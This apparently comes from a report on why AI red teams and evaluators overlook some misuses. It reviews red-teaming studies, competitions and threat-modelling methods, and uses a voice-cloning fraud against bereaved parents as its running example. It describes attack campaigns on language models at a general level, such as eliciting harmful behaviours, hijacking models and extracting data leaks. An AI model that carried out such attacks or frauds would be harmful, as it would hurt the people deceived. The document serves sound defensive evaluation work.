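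Other interviewees described limits on the harms they could look for. One tests a system that writes comments on social media posts. He works in a group of four, each monitoring a different set of keywords, and their discussions cover only those words. The crisis expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and internet monitoring firms had compiled, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. Testers who rely on such a list won't catch misuse that requires none of its terms. For example, a fraudster could impersonate a dead child using only ordinary, affectionate words.

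Few interviewees used any research about the people their work was supposed to protect. When the researchers asked who those people were, the answers were vague. One tester described them as people who easily believe others, and another mentioned only the customers of her company's platform.

In a position paper without new data, Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams usually focus on flaws in a model and neglect what happens when people use it within a larger system. They want red teams to start before development begins, by asking whether the project needs AI and how someone might turn the system into a weapon.

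They also cite research suggesting that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks, which come from people an organization trusts. This would fit Cushman and Phillips's suggestion of two systems, which implies that evaluators should find it easier to imagine a stranger abusing the voice-cloning assistant than a colleague doing it. However, few AI experts have studied how to protect an organization from its own staff, which is a separate specialty, so ignorance would explain the omission just as well.

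Red teams may miss some kinds of misuse because nobody tried to list them all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about red teaming in cybersecurity. The AI papers did not report a pre-engagement stage, in which the team plans the exercise before attacking, or a stage for analysing vulnerabilities. The cybersecurity papers covered more stages. The AI researchers may have planned without writing it up, but if many teams skip this planning, they start attacking before they have considered who might misuse the system and how.

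### What public exercises ask people to find

Public red-teaming exercises could provide better evidence than interviews, because many people take part and the organizers can record what they try. But in most recent large exercises, the organizers also decided what participants should look for.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a 2024 pilot exercise, open to any adult resident of the United States, in which 457 participants tried to make AI systems fail in three set ways. They had to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The organizers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an event at a security conference, where two teams attacked office software in six set categories of risk. The paper does not break down what participants tried.

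Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also set the topic of each of its challenges. In the first, launched in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries tested language models for harmful stereotypes. In the next, described in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 people from 14 countries looked for data leaks.

The largest competitions are even more specific about what participants should look for. In one competition run by the company Gray Swan, participants tried to make 22 models produce 44 harmful behaviours that the organizers had specified. Gray Swan (2025) reports that they made 1.8 million attempts in about a month, of which around 62,000, or roughly 3 per cent, succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency, describes another Gray Swan competition, in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models.

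These exercises therefore can't show which harms participants would have listed themselves. A full breakdown of attempts by type of harm would show only which of the organizers' targets people chose to attack and how often they succeeded. If participants neglected the cruellest of the 44 behaviours, distaste or difficulty would be a more likely reason than a failure of imagination, because they didn't have to think of the behaviours themselves.

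Some exercises have given testers a more open brief. In an exercise published in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues told testers to "make the AI behave badly" (quoted by Feffer and colleagues). More recently, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for "novel" vulnerabilities in two models that anyone can download (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). Records from such exercises would come closer to a threat list, but they would leave out anything a participant thought of but didn't try. A vulnerability can also be novel even if the misuse it allows is familiar.

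### Lists before release and harm afterwards

The most direct way to find gaps would be to compare a dated list of misuse scenarios from before a system's release with the misuse reported later. None of the studies discussed here does this, and outsiders would often struggle to. Feffer and colleagues found that some organizations publish their full red-teaming instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

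Incident studies allow a cruder comparison between the harms researchers focus on and the harms that occur. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The most common failures were unreliable outputs and bias, whereas academic research often focuses too much on deliberate attacks.

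Researchers seem to pay too much attention to people who mean harm, and too little to failures in which nobody does. People who were generally blind to wrongdoing would make the opposite mistake. But attackers have reason to hide, so the database may contain too few attacks. The paper also describes misuse as the most common threat from generative AI in particular, so the pattern may not hold for systems like the voice-cloning assistant.

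Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents. Most arose from how people used a system, and most harmed somebody other than the user. Such use isn't always criminal, and apparently includes students handing in generated essays. Still, the finding suggests that an evaluator who thinks only about customers will probably miss harm to people who never use the system, such as bereaved parents harmed by someone else's use of a voice-cloning assistant.

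Incident reports are a poor record of what evaluators failed to imagine. Journalists prefer shocking cases, so their coverage could make the worst misuses look more common than they are. A company's own monitoring may instead miss the same misuses as its red team if the people who designed it worked from the same list.

Individual cases show more clearly where the process failed, and three illustrate different failures.

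In the first, the experts apparently didn't foresee the problem. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI therapy tool that psychologists had helped to design and test. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from an AI, and the company used shortened versions. Nobody had done anything wrong, so moral impossibility bias can't explain why the psychologists missed the problem.

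In the second, developers almost certainly knew of the misuse but ranked it low, as with non-consensual intimate imagery and unlawful surveillance.

In the third case, the red team found the problem, but its managers didn't want to hear about it. An outsourced tester told the researchers about an exercise on weather prediction software. His team generated false reports of weather disasters and paused the sensors that supplied the system. At first, managers thought an entertaining version of the false reports might help promote the product, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Moral impossibility bias didn't stop the red team, since it had thought of a serious wrong and shown that it was possible.

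A more relevant case would be a severe misuse that needed no special skill, that a competent team left off its list, and that criminals later carried out. Even then, investigators would have to rule out the possibility that the team had discussed it and decided it was out of scope.

### Who the testers are

Evaluators who lack expertise should miss misuses that take special knowledge to think of, however morally shocking those misuses are. Moral impossibility bias should also make evaluators miss misuses that take no special knowledge to think of, and experts should have it too. Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that most company employees who do red teaming know little about languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing covers only English. Lack of expertise is therefore a plausible cause of many gaps, though this research doesn't show which misuses the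 employees missed.

Experts can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Majumdar and colleagues recount that before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence analysts agreed that Arab troop movements weren't a threat. Anticipating an attack was part of the analysts' job, and moral scruples don't stop people from imagining that an enemy will attack. So when professionals overlook something terrible, that isn't good evidence that they found it morally unthinkable.

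Testers recruited from a narrow group should miss problems outside their own experience. A team of young engineers, for example, may miss what goes wrong for old people. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* learned from a user survey that an elderly person who receives false information from an AI weather or disaster service is unlikely to trust it again. If narrow recruitment causes the gaps, different teams should miss different things, and outsiders should catch many of them. A bias that most people share would instead leave the same gap in every team.

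The two explanations are harder to separate when people disagree about whether an act is wrong. New recruits might think of such an act because they know more about it, or because they find it less wrong. For an act that nearly everyone condemns, such as robbing bereaved parents, a more diverse team should help mainly if someone on it has come across something similar.

### What the organizer asks for

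When an organizer fixes the categories, participants examine whatever is included and ignore whatever is left out, however mild or grave it is. In the meal planner exercise, nobody had a reason to look for any kind of fraud. This explanation has the most direct support, because organizers state their categories openly.

But organizers also have to think of misuses. If moral impossibility bias affected their choice of categories, it would affect everyone's results, and studying the participants would not reveal it. Researchers would need to examine the meetings where organizers made that choice.

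Paying testers for each successful attack gives them a reason to choose easy targets. If developers guard most carefully against the gravest harms, the easy targets will often be milder harms. Simulations by Feffer and colleagues offer some evidence that developers do guard this way. On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent of the time when they named loss of life or a specific lethal poison.

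A human tester who noticed such a difference could earn more by avoiding the gravest harms. The resulting gap would grow with wrongness, much as it would under moral impossibility bias, but it should disappear when the worse misuse is as easy to elicit as the milder one. Difficulty doesn't always increase in this way, since the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. These simulations used an AI model as the attacker, so they can't show how payment affects people.

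OpenAI's prize offer rewarded novelty, which should encourage testers to look for neglected vulnerabilities. Gray Swan instead awarded $171,800 for attacks on behaviours it had already specified, so its participants had little financial reason to think of others. In both cases, payment mainly influences which misuses people test. It would affect a threat list only if people left out ideas that seemed unlikely to win a prize.

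Legal limits could also lead red teams to miss more of the most immoral misuses, because laws tend to forbid the worst content. In many countries, for example, a tester who got a model to produce sexual images of children might be committing a crime. These limits should affect misuses whose output is illegal, but not equally wicked ones whose output looks innocent, such as a recording in which a child's voice asks for help. They also affect testing misuses more than listing them, since an evaluator can describe a crime without committing it.

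Outside red teams can also miss misuse because they lack permission to test a model. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply, and left those models out. This limits which systems outsiders test, but it has no obvious connection to how morally wrong a misuse is.

### Late ideas and short deadlines

A short deadline should shorten an evaluator's list of threats, but it may cut some kinds of ideas more than others. If less moral ideas come later, as they did in the lists that Srinivasan and colleagues collected, an evaluator who stops early will miss a larger share of them than of other ideas.

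Red teams often start late. *Organization Matters* counted 11 cases in which red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four in which it began just before release. At that point, a serious discovery can delay the product. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. A team under such pressure may stop looking for new threats even if it has time left.

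The usual way to test for a deadline effect would be to give people more time and see whether they think of the misuses they missed. This would distinguish the deadline's effect from moral impossibility bias if the bias kept immoral ideas from ever coming to mind, because extra time would then help little. But the bias might only delay those ideas, and the team would miss any that hadn't come to mind by the deadline. Extra time would then let the team find them, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the deadline was the only reason they were missed.

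### Harmless outputs and harmful uses

An evaluator who judges a system by its immediate outputs will miss misuses in which the output looks harmless. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues call immediate outputs first-order effects, and they call what follows when people use a system second-order effects. They think AI benchmarks are good at measuring first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive, but poor at capturing how people act on those outputs.

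This seems to explain well why the evaluator in the running example missed the case of the dead child. The recording might contain nothing offensive, and the harm depends on who hears it and what that person has lost. But the harm of a prank call also depends on who hears it, and the evaluator did list prank calls. An evaluator who attended only to outputs should have missed both. To separate this explanation from moral impossibility bias, researchers could compare misuses with equally innocent outputs and see whether evaluators miss the graver ones more often.

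The general public also seems to notice what appears on the screen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States to consider scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The researchers based the 24 scenarios on a taxonomy of failures and partly on real incidents, and eight experts checked which failures they illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as developers collecting data in problematic ways.

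Participants may have missed developers taking people's data without permission because users see the chatbot's answer, not how the company obtained the data behind it. Taking the data may be wrong, so someone could also argue for a moral explanation, but that is less simple. The scenarios about malicious use were also fairly mild. In one, students use the chatbot to generate conspiracy theories during a class, and in another, a writer invents a fatal train accident, so the survey can't show whether people overlook more extreme wrongs.

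### Why existing data can't separate the explanations

The worst misuses are usually also rarer than milder ones, harder to elicit from a guarded model and more likely to be illegal to test. So even if evaluators omit them most often, that would not be enough to establish moral impossibility bias. Researchers would also need ratings of how wrong, familiar and difficult each scenario is, and none of the exercises described in this section includes both these ratings and lists of misuses that people made freely.

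Interviews have a different limitation, which is that red-teamers can remember a keyword list, a deadline or an impatient manager, but can't report a misuse that never came to mind. Organizational causes will therefore tend to dominate interview studies whether or not moral impossibility bias exists. The bias's absence from *Organization Matters* is only weak evidence against it, particularly because the researchers didn't ask about it.

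The data count against the broad hypothesis that evaluators generally fail to think of deliberate wrongdoing. Many researchers concentrate on attackers, and competition organizers can specify dozens of harmful behaviours. Evaluators may still overlook unfamiliar and extreme wrongs because they find them unthinkable, but none of the documented gaps yet requires that explanation. Missing expertise, fixed categories and attention to outputs explain them well enough. However, somebody had to notice these gaps for them to be documented, so they would not include a misuse that both evaluators and critics found unthinkable.

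## Instructions meant to widen the search

Missing expertise and fixed categories may explain most of the known gaps in threat lists, but a company might still want to guard against moral impossibility bias if doing so took almost no effort. The easiest remedy is a debiasing instruction, a short direction meant to change how people think about a task without giving them a procedure. An organizer could tell evaluators to take longer, watch out for the bias, think like an attacker, or assume the worst has already happened.

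Psychologists have studied versions of these instructions using tasks such as finding uses for a brick, forecasting conflicts and reviewing plans. None of the experiments below asked people to list misuses of an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence about whether such instructions would improve that kind of list.

### Taking more time

A few seconds of reflection removes most of the effect that an action's wrongness has on whether people judge it possible, at least when a researcher supplies the action. Extra time may or may not also help people think of such an action themselves.

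Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, gave 133 students ten minutes to type unusual uses for a brick. Software recorded when each idea arrived, and three raters who didn't know the order scored the ideas for creativity. Students produced 13.6 ideas on average, with a burst in the first two minutes. Later ideas came more slowly but were more creative, although the improvement flattened towards the end. Psychologists have known about this pattern, called the serial order effect, since the 1950s.

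Beaty and Silvia think that people's ideas improve over time mainly because they change how they search, whereas the usual explanation is that thoughts take time to spread from obvious associations to remote, more creative ones. They cite a study by Gilhooly and colleagues in which people thought aloud during a similar task. About 97 per cent began by recalling uses they already knew, which produced the least creative ideas. Many never stopped, but most eventually switched to a better method, such as mentally taking the object apart and finding uses for the pieces.

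To compare the two explanations, Beaty and Silvia also measured fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The higher students scored, the less their ideas improved over time, and the highest scorers' first ideas were practically as good as their last. These students typed their first idea about as quickly as everyone else (the correlation between intelligence and delay was −0.04), so they hadn't just been waiting for the obvious ideas to pass. If good ideas simply took time, they should have needed that time too. Beaty and Silvia acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they didn't observe anyone's strategy.

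Someone listing misuses of the voice-cloning assistant would probably start by recalling frauds from the news. Spending an extra hour trying to recall more may not help much. It may help more to ask a different question, such as whose voice would make a listener do almost anything. A dead child's voice is a natural answer, even for someone who has never heard of such a fraud.

However, the raters scored creativity, not immorality. More encouragingly, the later options in the lists Srinivasan and colleagues collected were also less moral, but those participants were trying to solve problems, not find harms. The fraud in the running example isn't especially clever, so if an evaluator misses it because it is cruel, the serial order effect doesn't show whether more time would help.

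Evaluators may also stop searching too early. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, Lucas and Nordgren (2015) asked 24 students in the week before Thanksgiving to spend ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at the dinner. The students listed 21.8 on average and predicted that they would think of 9.8 more in another ten minutes, but they thought of 15.0. The later ideas were also slightly more original than the earlier ones (1.88 versus 1.76 on a three-point scale).

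That was a small study, but Lucas and Nordgren found that people underestimated themselves on a range of other creative tasks too. They attribute this to how difficult creative thinking feels, which people take as a sign that they have few ideas left. In one of their studies, the difficulty made people less willing to invest in a chance to continue, and they earned less as a result.

Evaluators should therefore distrust the feeling that there are no misuses left to find. "Carry on for ten minutes after you think you have finished" is a sensible instruction. Kellogg Insight (2016) cautions that the results may not apply to work that lasts hours, days or weeks, as some red-teaming exercises do.

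Nordgren's rule, according to the same article, is to judge the solutions so far and continue if they are inadequate. This works in a meeting that needs one good idea, but it works badly for a threat list because evaluators can't tell from the list what is missing. A page of familiar voice frauds, for example, looks adequate to them.

### Warning people or redirecting them

An organizer could warn evaluators about the bias, for example by saying, "People tend to overlook immoral acts, so try not to." The warning might help an evaluator who thinks of the case of the dead child but starts to dismiss it, because they could recognize "nobody could do that" as the mistake they were warned about. It seems less likely to help an evaluator who never thinks of the case.

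The experiment with months by Morris and colleagues is another reason for doubt. The researchers told participants that the points were irrelevant, but the points still influenced which months came to mind. However, the researchers didn't say that the points might bias anyone, so an explicit warning could work better.

The alternative is to tell people what to consider. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attribute several biases in social judgment to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They predicted that inducing people to consider the opposite would make them less biased. Their two experiments concerned how people interpret new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

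In both tasks, people start with a belief and can consider its opposite. The instruction should therefore be most useful once an evaluator has thought of a misuse and is judging whether it is possible or likely. An evaluator who thinks "no parent would fall for that" could ask why a parent might, and may realize that a grieving parent would badly want the voice to be real.

Considering the opposite seems less likely to help with option generation, because an evaluator who has never thought of the fraud has no belief about it to reverse. They could instead reverse a broader belief, such as that the assistant will comfort bereaved families by letting them hear a relative again. Asking how it could hurt those families would bring them close to thinking of the fraud. But it's easy to pick the right belief when you already know about the fraud. A real evaluator would have to reverse dozens of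 beliefs about the assistant, and most of those reversals would reveal nothing useful.

Simply describing the kind of idea the organizer wants may be more effective. Beaty and Silvia told their students to "be creative", and note that earlier research found better ideas when people received this instruction. In the revenge studies, people asked to think of harmful ideas mostly did. So "list the cruellest things somebody could do with this assistant" seems more promising than a lecture about moral blind spots, because it changes what the evaluator looks for. The evaluator might then concentrate on spectacular crimes and forget petty ones, so an organizer would probably want to ask for both.

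### Thinking like the attacker

Telling evaluators to "think like an attacker" could help them come up with misuses by giving them someone else's goals. It could also help them judge which misuses an offender would attempt. The most relevant experiments are about this second effect.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They define "role thinking" as considering how the parties to a conflict will see the situation in order to predict their decisions. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 other students. The forecasts covered nine conflicts whose real outcomes the researchers knew.

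Role thinking did not make the forecasts more accurate. Green and Armstrong point out that earlier research had found people's unaided forecasts to be little better than guesses, so forecasts made with role thinking were also little better than guesses.

Acting out the conflicts worked much better. When groups of novices took on the roles and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. In Knowledge at Wharton, Armstrong describes similar results from earlier work on five conflicts. People who made forecasts without help were right 27 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance, and 21 game theorists, who study strategic decisions, were right 28 per cent of the time. When 352 students acted out the same situations, they were right 61 per cent of the time.

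Green and Armstrong conclude that thinking hard about a conflict isn't enough to predict what groups of people will decide. One plausible reason is that each side's choices depend on how the other responds, and it is hard for one person to keep track of both. A fraud is similar, because what the fraudster says next depends on what the parent says.

A team could therefore have one evaluator play the fraudster and another play the parent. The fraudster might find that the parent asks a question only the child could answer, and the parent might learn how tempting it is to stay on the line. This would help the team judge whether the fraud could work, and might correct the assumption that wrongdoers are inept. But somebody first has to think of including a bereaved parent. Otherwise the team will only make a milder scenario, such as a prank call, more realistic.

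These results are less discouraging for role thinking because forecasting also differs from listing threats. Participants had to predict the one decision that people actually made, whereas an evaluator lists many things that people might do, and a misuse that never happens only adds a line to the list. Role thinking could therefore add useful scenarios even if it doesn't improve forecasts. By the same reasoning, the 60 per cent figure doesn't show that acting improves coverage. Each performance produces one outcome, so a team would need many performances to explore many misuses.

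ACCA's *A matter of perspective* reports that Epley and colleagues ran 25 experiments in which 2,816 Americans and Israelis predicted other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Imagining the other person's perspective never improved accuracy and seemed to reduce it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, Epley explains that perspective taking works only if a person can imagine the other perspective correctly. For example, someone who has no idea what it is like to be poor won't find out by imagining it.

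Most evaluators presumably know little about what it is like to be a professional fraudster. If they think of fraudsters as clumsy, trying harder to think like one will only give them a more detailed picture of a clumsy fraudster. They would probably learn more from an hour with a fraud investigator.

### Assuming the harm has happened

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and tries to explain why. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the steps of the version that Klein published in 2007:

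1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or caution.
4. Everyone reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

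The full version is a procedure, but an organizer could fit its main idea into a short instruction: "It is a year from now, and somebody has used our voice-cloning assistant to do something so cruel that we have withdrawn it. What did they do?" The instruction has to say that somebody acted cruelly, because people who are told only that the product failed will probably talk about high costs and robotic accents.

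This instruction could help at several steps. An evaluator can hardly object that nobody could do such a thing, because the leader has just said that somebody did. Writing privately and taking turns may also make it easier to share a vile idea. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing algorithms for air campaign planners. A member who had been silent until the premortem pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

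It is less clear how much a premortem helps people think of new things. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, and says that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. Collins points out that the increase of about 30 per cent was in the number of reasons participants gave, and that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. By analogy, an evaluator who would have listed ten misuses of the assistant might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be variations on prank calls.

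An instruction like this also makes the event certain and puts it in the past. Collins describes the 1989 comparison as one between an event that has definitely occurred and one that may occur, so it changes both certainty and time. If certainty is what helps, organizers could just say "Somebody will use this assistant for a cruel fraud. Describe it." Evaluators would need to imagine that the fraud is already over if the benefit comes from looking back.

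Later studies have mostly measured confidence. Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Veinott and colleagues attribute this both to treating failure as certain and to focusing on the reasons for it. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

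Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a problem closer to AI misuse. In the first experiment, 53 students reviewed a university's plan to give everyone five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Some imagined the plan had completely failed, some imagined it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two groups (p = .024), and only the failure group differed from the control group.

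This result helps a little with the question of certainty and time. Students who imagined success also looked back from the future on a definite outcome, but their confidence didn't fall. So neither certainty nor the change in time is enough to make people doubt a plan, and thinking about failure also matters. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with a group stage, and the difference in confidence was not significant.

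An evaluator's confidence in the assistant's safeguards is a poor measure of how many threats they have considered. Evaluators who become less confident may keep looking for longer, which would be useful, but they can lose confidence without thinking of any new threats. If their confidence recovers once they have proposed some solutions, they may stop looking too early.

The best evidence that premortems improve lists of risks comes from an experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016), which Collins also describes. The researchers put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. Senior faculty scored the lists without knowing which method each team had used.

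The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the "black swans". *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the technique, describes these as unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. The plan came from a real case in which people had missed these risks, so the researchers could check each team's list against what had gone wrong. This check comes closer to measuring coverage than anything else in this research.

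The torpedo experiment gives companies a decent reason to try a premortem on the voice-cloning assistant, but it doesn't show that a premortem counteracts moral impossibility bias, because people can foresee a fuse going off too early without imagining anything immoral. The premortem teams might have done better because imagining failure gave them new ideas, or because it made them more willing to mention ideas they already had. Gallop and colleagues partly credit the technique with countering deliberate ignorance, which suggests that some people had been avoiding risks they could have seen.

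Premortems can also lead people to blame things outside their control. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people, who made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining a bad result reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. But it also led people to blame factors such as the weather or bad luck, and it made no difference to whether they took action to improve their results.

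Evaluators who imagine a scandal involving the voice-cloning assistant might similarly blame it on an ingenious criminal or a gullible parent. This is less of a problem for a threat list than for a health goal, because offenders really are outside the company's control and belong on the list. But evaluators may write "a determined criminal got round our safeguards" and feel they have explained what happened. The organizer can prevent this by requiring them to state who used the assistant to do what to whom.

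## Checklists, trees, roles and model assistance

Structured elicitation means drawing out ideas with a fixed procedure, such as a checklist, a tree, a role or a set of prompts. For example, an organizer can give evaluators a short form where they fill in who used the assistant to do what to whom. When people list misuses from memory, nothing shows which ones they never thought of, whereas a missed misuse leaves an empty box on a form that somebody has to fill or explain.

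A form might therefore avoid moral impossibility bias during option generation, the first step. People don't have to think of a whole forbidden act themselves, because the form supplies its parts, most of which are harmless on their own.

### A grid for the running example

Suppose the team testing the voice-cloning assistant makes four lists before anyone suggests a misuse:

- Actors: a stranger, an acquaintance of the victim, a customer, an employee of the company
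- Motives: money, revenge, amusement, control over somebody
- Victims: the person whose voice it is, a member of the public, someone who loves that person, someone grieving for that person
- Harms: lost money, distress, a damaged reputation, physical danger

Taking one entry from each list gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. For each, the team writes down a misuse or a reason there isn't one. The table shows part of the grid for an actor who is a stranger and leaves out the type of harm.

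| Victim | Money | Amusement |
|---|---|---|
| The person whose voice it is | Fake advertisement in a celebrity's voice | Embarrassing clip of a teacher |
| A member of the public | False charity appeal in a celebrity's voice | Prank call |
| Someone who loves that person | Call from a "relative" who needs money | False news of an accident |
| Someone grieving for that person | ? | ? |

The evaluator in the example had already thought of the fake advertisement and the prank call. The case they missed belongs under "money" in the bottom row. The question in that cell is how a stranger could use the assistant to take money from someone grieving for the person whose voice it uses. That covers most of the scenario, and the evaluator only has to realize that the voice could be a child's.

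Without the bottom row, the evaluator would fill in the row above with the familiar fraud about a relative who needs money, then move on. Somebody has to think of grieving people, but that is much easier than thinking of a fraud against them, because there is nothing immoral about grief. A company that sells cloned voices has probably already considered bereaved families as customers. Teams could start their list of victims with everyone the company hopes to help.

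The grid may also help at later steps. An evaluator who thinks nobody could commit the fraud has to write that in the cell, where a colleague can disagree. Evaluators embarrassed by a vile idea can explain that they needed one to fill the cell.

The main drawback is the amount of work, since 256 combinations at two minutes each take more than eight hours. A team in a hurry will skip some, probably the ones that look absurd, and so will be relying on default possibility judgments again. Drawing combinations at random would prevent this, but a small random sample could also miss the important one.

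### Threat modelling in computer security

Security engineers already have several procedures for finding threats, and these differ mainly in where they tell people to start.

An attack tree starts with a feared event. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a 2013 survey, analysts using methods based on threat trees put this event at the root and then work out its causes or consequences, branch by branch. For the assistant, the root might be "a criminal robs a parent by imitating their child", and the branches would set out what has to happen first. This should help a team judge whether the fraud could work. It helps less with thinking of the fraud, because the team must already have thought of it to put it at the root, unless they start with a vaguer root, such as "the assistant harms a family", that leads them to it.

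To develop misuse cases, analysts take each intended use of a system and consider how someone could do harm through it. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes this method as relying on experts to think creatively, without a checklist of possible threats.

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, does use a checklist. Its name stands for six kinds of threat:

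- spoofing (impersonating a legitimate user or program)
- tampering
- repudiation (being able to deny having done something)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining access to protected resources)

Analysts using STRIDE first draw a diagram of how data move between users, programs and data stores. They then use a table to see which of the six kinds of threat apply to each element, and a catalogue of 12 trees to find specific threats to check. They would probably miss the impersonation of a dead child, although it resembles spoofing, one of the six kinds. The diagram would show the customer who makes the recording but not the parent who hears it, because the parent never uses the product.

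The other two methods start with people. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are physical cards that a team sorts and discusses. They cover the human impact of an attack and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods, much like the grid above. With Persona non Grata, from DePaul University, a team invents a particular attacker and works out that person's motivations, goals, skills and possible misuses. The team has to write down each of these in turn, which a bare instruction to think like an attacker doesn't require.

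Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, gives the example of "Mike", a contractor who is bitter that a local authority turned him down for a job and decides to release sewage into parks and rivers. A team that invented a fraudster looking for easy victims might well think of bereaved parents as targets, but it would think of more prank calls if it invented a bored teenager instead.

### How much the methods find

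Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students. Scandariato and colleagues report that attack trees might lead people to identify more threats, but that the experiment didn't assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. The experiment therefore doesn't measure false alarms or misses. Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) later compared the two methods outside the university in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) credits both Opdahl and Sindre and Karpati and colleagues with finding that attack trees allowed better analysis.

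Scandariato and colleagues counted errors as well as threats. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams used STRIDE to analyse an online newspaper system, spending an average of 25 hours per team. Two of the researchers then checked the reports independently.

The average team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. On average, about 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but it found only 36 per cent of the threats present. The best team found 53 and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. In a third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with more security built in, and on average 76 per cent of the threats reported were correct and 31 per cent of those present were found.

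These students had a detailed checklist, plenty of time and a grade at stake, but they missed most of what was on the list. The researchers checked the two categories with the most omissions for threats that teams kept forgetting and found none. Their impression was that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. The omissions look more like overload than a shared blind spot, although the threats were technical and few would have seemed morally unthinkable.

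The study counted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in the catalogue the students were using, and as overlooked only if it was in that catalogue. This is an important limitation here, because if the catalogue had left out a real threat, a team's report of it would have been marked as a false alarm, and a team that missed it would have lost nothing. The 36 per cent therefore measures how well teams worked through the catalogue, but not how much of the real danger the catalogue covered.

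A less formal result from the third year is more encouraging. The four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they were "very idealistic", in the researchers' words, and didn't consider that somebody might exploit the system's own functions to get round the access rules. Afterwards they thought about such abuse more systematically, and often wanted the system to prove its identity to customers to prevent scams. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams and they had little control over other influences. Still, it is a rare case in which people seem to have ignored wrongdoing until they used a procedure that required them to look for it.

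Mead's comparison covers three of the methods. More than 250 people, from novices to professionals, took part in studies at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system. The results cover 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using Persona non Grata.

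Together, teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but individual teams varied a lot. Teams using Persona non Grata found a narrower set more consistently, and results with STRIDE varied greatly. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. With some methods, there were types of threat that no team found.

The researchers used a professionals' list of threats as their standard. Some methods produced many threats that weren't on the list, which Mead says may be false alarms or "just unusual". This uncertainty is small for ordinary security work but crucial for moral impossibility bias, because a threat that the professionals also found unthinkable would look like a false alarm.

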